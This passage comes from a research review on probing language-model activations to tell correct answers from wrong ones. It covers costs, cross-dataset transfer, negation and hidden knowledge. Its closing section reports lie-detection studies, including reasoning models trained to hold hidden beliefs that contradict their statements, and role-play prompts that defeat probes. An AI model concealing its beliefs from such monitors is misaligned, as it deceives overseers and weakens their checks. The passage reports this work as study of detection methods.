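Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that their method answers questions without generating text, but this is also true of log-probability scoring, their baseline, and of letter prompting. All three need only forward passes, which are runs of a given text through the model.

The number of passes can be misleading, because their length varies. A rough measure of computation is the number of tokens the model processes. With $K$ options of $a$ tokens each, a question of $n$ tokens and $T$ tokens of written reasoning, the totals are

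$$\text{letters: } n + Ka, \qquad \text{separate scoring: } K(n+a), \qquad \text{reasoning: } n + Ka + T.$$

Here are the totals for a question of 60 tokens with four options of 5 tokens each and 200 tokens of reasoning, about Llama's average in the tests by Mehrafarin and Konstas:

| Method | Forward passes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Letter prompting, with or without a probe | 1 | 80 |
| Query-key score | 1 | 80 |
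| Log-probability of each option | 4 | 260 |
| Norm Voting or mean direction | 4 | 260 |
| Letter prompting with five solved examples | 1 | 480 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | about 200 | 280 |

By this measure, scoring four options separately takes nearly as much computation as reasoning. In practice, reasoning takes much longer because the model must generate reasoning tokens one at a time but can process prompt tokens in parallel. Software can also store the keys and values for text that several inputs share, which reduces separate scoring to about 80 tokens and lets the model process the solved examples only once for a whole test.

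Methods that read an intermediate layer can save computation by stopping there, while log-probability scoring and letter prompting need every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for the mean direction is about 65% of the way through the network, so stopping there would save roughly a third of the computation in each pass.

Setting up the mean direction takes about 250 passes, or five minutes on one GPU. Fifty of those passes are for empty answers and aren't needed for the direction between correct and wrong answers. Scoring 500 test questions takes 25 minutes. Park and colleagues ran 6,714 training inputs through the model for their ARC probe. PriDe averages 1.15 passes per question if it runs 5% of four-option questions with the options in four orders. Finding the recovering activations takes far more computation, since Mehrafarin and Konstas had to test about 1.8 million activations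 in a single layer of Llama, running the model once for each.

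## Transfer to new datasets and to answers the model writes

Most activation-based methods need new labelled examples for each task. A probe that worked on every task would need them only once, and would be better evidence that models represent correctness itself. Park and colleagues' probes and Armstrong and colleagues' mean direction worked better on some new datasets than on others, but each came from a single dataset. Other researchers have trained on many datasets together, or tested probes on sentences and answers that look less like those in a benchmark.

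### One probe trained on 41 datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first repeated the usual approach with Llama 2 7B Chat. A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA correctly classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers, but only 54.4% of the answers in eight other datasets, where guessing gets 50%.

They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other tasks: short factual questions, summaries and text completion. The procedure has four steps:

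1. Train a separate probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads, using examples from all 41 datasets.
2. For each dataset, find the one or two heads with the most accurate probes.
3. Join the outputs of all these heads into one long vector per answer.
4. Fit the final probe to these vectors, by logistic regression or by taking the difference in means.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the eight test datasets. "Asking" means giving the model solved examples from the data in the first column, then having it choose the word "correct" or "wrong" for each answer.

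| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Asking | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| Also datasets from the same task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| Also the test dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 85.2 |

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets is 410 in total, fewer than the number of questions in TruthfulQA.

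GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets that had none, so a probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. That can't explain most of the transfer, because the difference in means averages 71.5% on the four test datasets that come with their own wrong options (SciQ, Story Cloze, HellaSwag and COPA) and 69.4% on the other four.

A probe that is 70% accurate at telling correct from incorrect answers is weak at choosing among answer options. If its scores for correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with the same spread, it would choose the correct option out of four about 57% of the time. It may do better in practice, because choosing the highest score doesn't need a threshold, and a threshold fitted on other datasets can be wrong for a new one.

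The lead over asking the model also varies. For Mistral 7B, the difference in means scored 77.1%, almost 13 points more than the best output-based method. For Llama 2 13B Chat, it scored 73.9%, compared with 72.7% from asking the model.

### Transfer between similar skills

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, are more sceptical of a universal signal. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, and trained probes to predict which answers were correct. The probes used activations from the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token. The difference may help explain why Armstrong and colleagues' direction, which uses activations from the last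 token, failed on full-sentence answers.

Most probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset had an AUROC above 0.5 on the others. However, a baseline that uses only the output, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, did about as well. The probes beat it mainly when two datasets required similar skills. For example, probes transferred between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require factual recall, and between datasets that test common sense. The measure was also generous because the researchers used the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that consistently gave wrong answers higher scores counted as a success.

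They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth. This conflicts less with the 41-dataset result than it seems, because they trained each probe on only one dataset, and the TruthfulQA probe of Liu and colleagues failed in the same way. It is still unclear whether a probe trained on many datasets would beat the lowest-logit baseline, which is stronger than the answer probabilities Liu and colleagues used.

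Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the task harder. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about which country a city is in also worked on two such statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, although these require the same facts. A probe trained on the counting statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contain some readable information about them that the simpler probe misses. Probes for arithmetic with one operation also lost much of their accuracy on problems with two or three operations.

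### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods, including CCS, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. A shorter version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, gives the model as LLaMA 30B. In the best-known failure, classifiers trained on plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on statements containing "not". They also argue that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs.

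A small calculation shows how negation can mislead a probe. Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $P$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a probe's score is

$$s = a\,T + b\,TP.$$

For plain statements this equals $(a+b)\,T$, and for negated ones $(a-b)\,T$. If $b$ is larger than $a$ and both are positive, the probe ranks plain statements correctly and negated ones in reverse. Training on plain statements alone can't prevent this, because $T$ and $TP$ are equal for all of them. In statements about cities, $TP$ is 1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether the statement affirms or denies that it is. A probe that only detects this match will classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

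Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements was nearly perfect on new plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, it worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse explained more than the other.

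Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had described both directions in *Truth is Universal* and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements for a classifier designed to use them. The results by layer suggest that using a later layer may solve much of the problem without a special classifier.

In June 2025, Bao and colleagues replied that the failure lies in the weaker models and not in the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted the topics on which the AUROC for negated statements was above 0.5:

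| Model | Topics with transfer to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but even an AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, counts as success. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller model, might also have succeeded on more topics at a later layer, since Bao and colleagues used activations from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong.

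When people choose answers with a probe, a reversal does the most harm if some options are denials and others aren't, as in many TruthfulQA questions. If every option is a plain assertion, even a probe that fails on negation can rank them correctly.

Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes weren't creating the signal themselves. On a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU answers than probes trained on MMLU. This result, like the ARC direction outperforming the one fitted to MMLU biology, suggests that clean examples from other datasets can be more useful than a few difficult ones from the task itself.

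### More plausible false statements

Many of the false statements in this research are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject these by detecting that the words don't belong together. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues therefore built false statements to which the model assigns high probability (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025).

They took a template, such as one giving the atomic number of an element, and filled it in with each value in the dataset. They then used the model to compute each sentence's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They dropped a fact if the true sentence wasn't among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, since the model probably hadn't learned it. They drew one false sentence at random from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the likelier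 ones.

Their probe, introduced in an earlier study, was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could also pick up non-linear patterns. On the five topics common to both sets, its average accuracy with Llama 2 7B fell from 83% on the old statements to 74% on the new ones. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% on cities, but from 79% to 58% on animals. Training on the new statements raised the average only to 77%.

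Answers written by the model were much harder for the probe to classify. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, had GPT-4o mini label them, and kept the questions on which about half the answers were correct. Trained and tested on such answers, the probe averaged 56% to 59% with Llama 2 7B, depending on the layer, and 56% to 58% with OPT-6.7B. Adjusting the threshold didn't help.

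Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of questions. Each question has about as many correct answers as incorrect ones, so recognising hard questions doesn't help, and the probe has to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Choosing an answer requires the same ability, so 59% may be a more realistic figure than the AUROCs above 0.8 in other experiments. However, the model is least certain on these questions, and both models are old.

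### Hidden knowledge in sampled answers

For questions without listed options, one can have the model write many answers and use a probe to choose among them. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, is the most careful test of this. They define a model's knowledge of a question $q$, relative to some method of scoring answers, as

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

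$K$ is pairwise accuracy within a single question. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations has a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote 1,000 answers per question, and another language model labelled them. If the reference answer wasn't among the 1,000, the researchers added it. They trained a linear probe on separate questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The model could answer most of these training questions.

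The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output-based score was always the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct.

The definition covers every possible output-based score, but the experiment tested only three. The probe also had labelled training data, which the output-based scores did not. Still, a misplaced threshold like the one Villuri and colleagues found can't explain this gap, because moving a threshold doesn't change how the answers to a question rank.

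The researchers illustrate the result with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and every BMW answer less than that, so its $K$ was 1.

The gains from using the probe to choose an answer are much smaller than the gap in $K$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

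| How the answer is chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, most probable token each time | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sampled answer | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common sampled answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
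| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe is only 1.4 points better on average than picking the sampled answer with the highest probability. Gemma has the largest gap in $K$ but gains just half a point. A probe can rank many more pairs correctly and still rarely put a correct answer first.

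In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct, so no selection method could help. In 9% of all questions, the model had never written the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer once the researchers added it. In most of these cases (7.2% of all questions), the model had also written no other correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can encode perfect knowledge of an answer and practically never produce it.

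Luck could account for some of these cases. A random score would rank the added answer above $n$ distinct wrong ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/5 for the Volvo question, with its four distinct wrong answers. The 7.2% corresponds to about 13% of the questions without a correct sampled answer. A random score would reach the same rate if each of those questions had around seven distinct wrong answers. A comparison with this chance level would make the claim stronger.

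Orgad and colleagues also used their probes to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of TriviaQA questions. The largest gains came where the model had no preference for the correct answer. But they grouped questions by how often the model was right, which exaggerates these gains. For example, one group contains questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time. Picking the most common answer almost always fails there by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look better.

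A probe can also discard doubtful answers instead of choosing one. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per TriviaQA question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% of these answers were correct. Their probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### Length and format as a rival explanation

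Written answers differ in ways that have little to do with what the model knows. For example, some are much longer than others, and some break off before reaching a conclusion. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tested how much a probe adds to these visible clues. Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, wrote four answers to each logic puzzle, and a linear probe on its activations chose one.

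Kirin counted only the questions for which the model had written both correct and incorrect answers. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of these 39 questions, while random choice would get 23.0 on average. A second selector used no activations, only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether there was a final-answer line and whether the text had hit the token limit. It picked a correct answer for 35.

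For 34 of these questions, at least one answer contained no readable conclusion, and for 26 of them, a selector could guarantee a correct choice just by avoiding such answers. Kirin therefore sampled again until every question had four answers with a readable conclusion. The probe was then right on 27 of 32 questions and the rival selector on 24, while random choice would average 20.7 correct. The probe's lead was 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 25, so the test is too small to show whether the activations helped.

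Kirin also read the activations after 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same tokens did so in 75%. Both worked mostly by detecting which answer would reach its conclusion sooner, which was usually the incorrect one.

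Transfer to the model's own answers was poor. Kirin had trained other probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, where many of the wrong ones were corrupted copies of correct answers. When these probes were used to distinguish the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, which is at or below chance. This test had only 16 questions, but Servedio and colleagues found the same kind of failure.

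### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, though Bao and colleagues went up to 70 billion. The largest test comes from research on lie detection, which aims to detect when a model is saying something it represents as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

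Cooney also trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities both did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from Cooney's method for verifying the hidden beliefs, which favoured those that were visible in the reasoning.

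Cooney's tests of lie detection use a model that says something false on purpose, but a method for choosing answers has to help when the model is mistaken. The improvement in lie detection with capability is encouraging for choosing answers, but experiments on choosing answers from activations seem to have used only models far smaller than a trillion parameters. Tulchinskii and colleagues, for instance, tested models of up to 72 billion.

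A role-play test is closer to selection because it compares answers given under the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people had checked. They then tested whether eight published probes still flagged the falsehoods. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same character prompt. A probe can do well on a set with mixed prompts by recognising which prompts lead to false answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers that all follow the same prompt.
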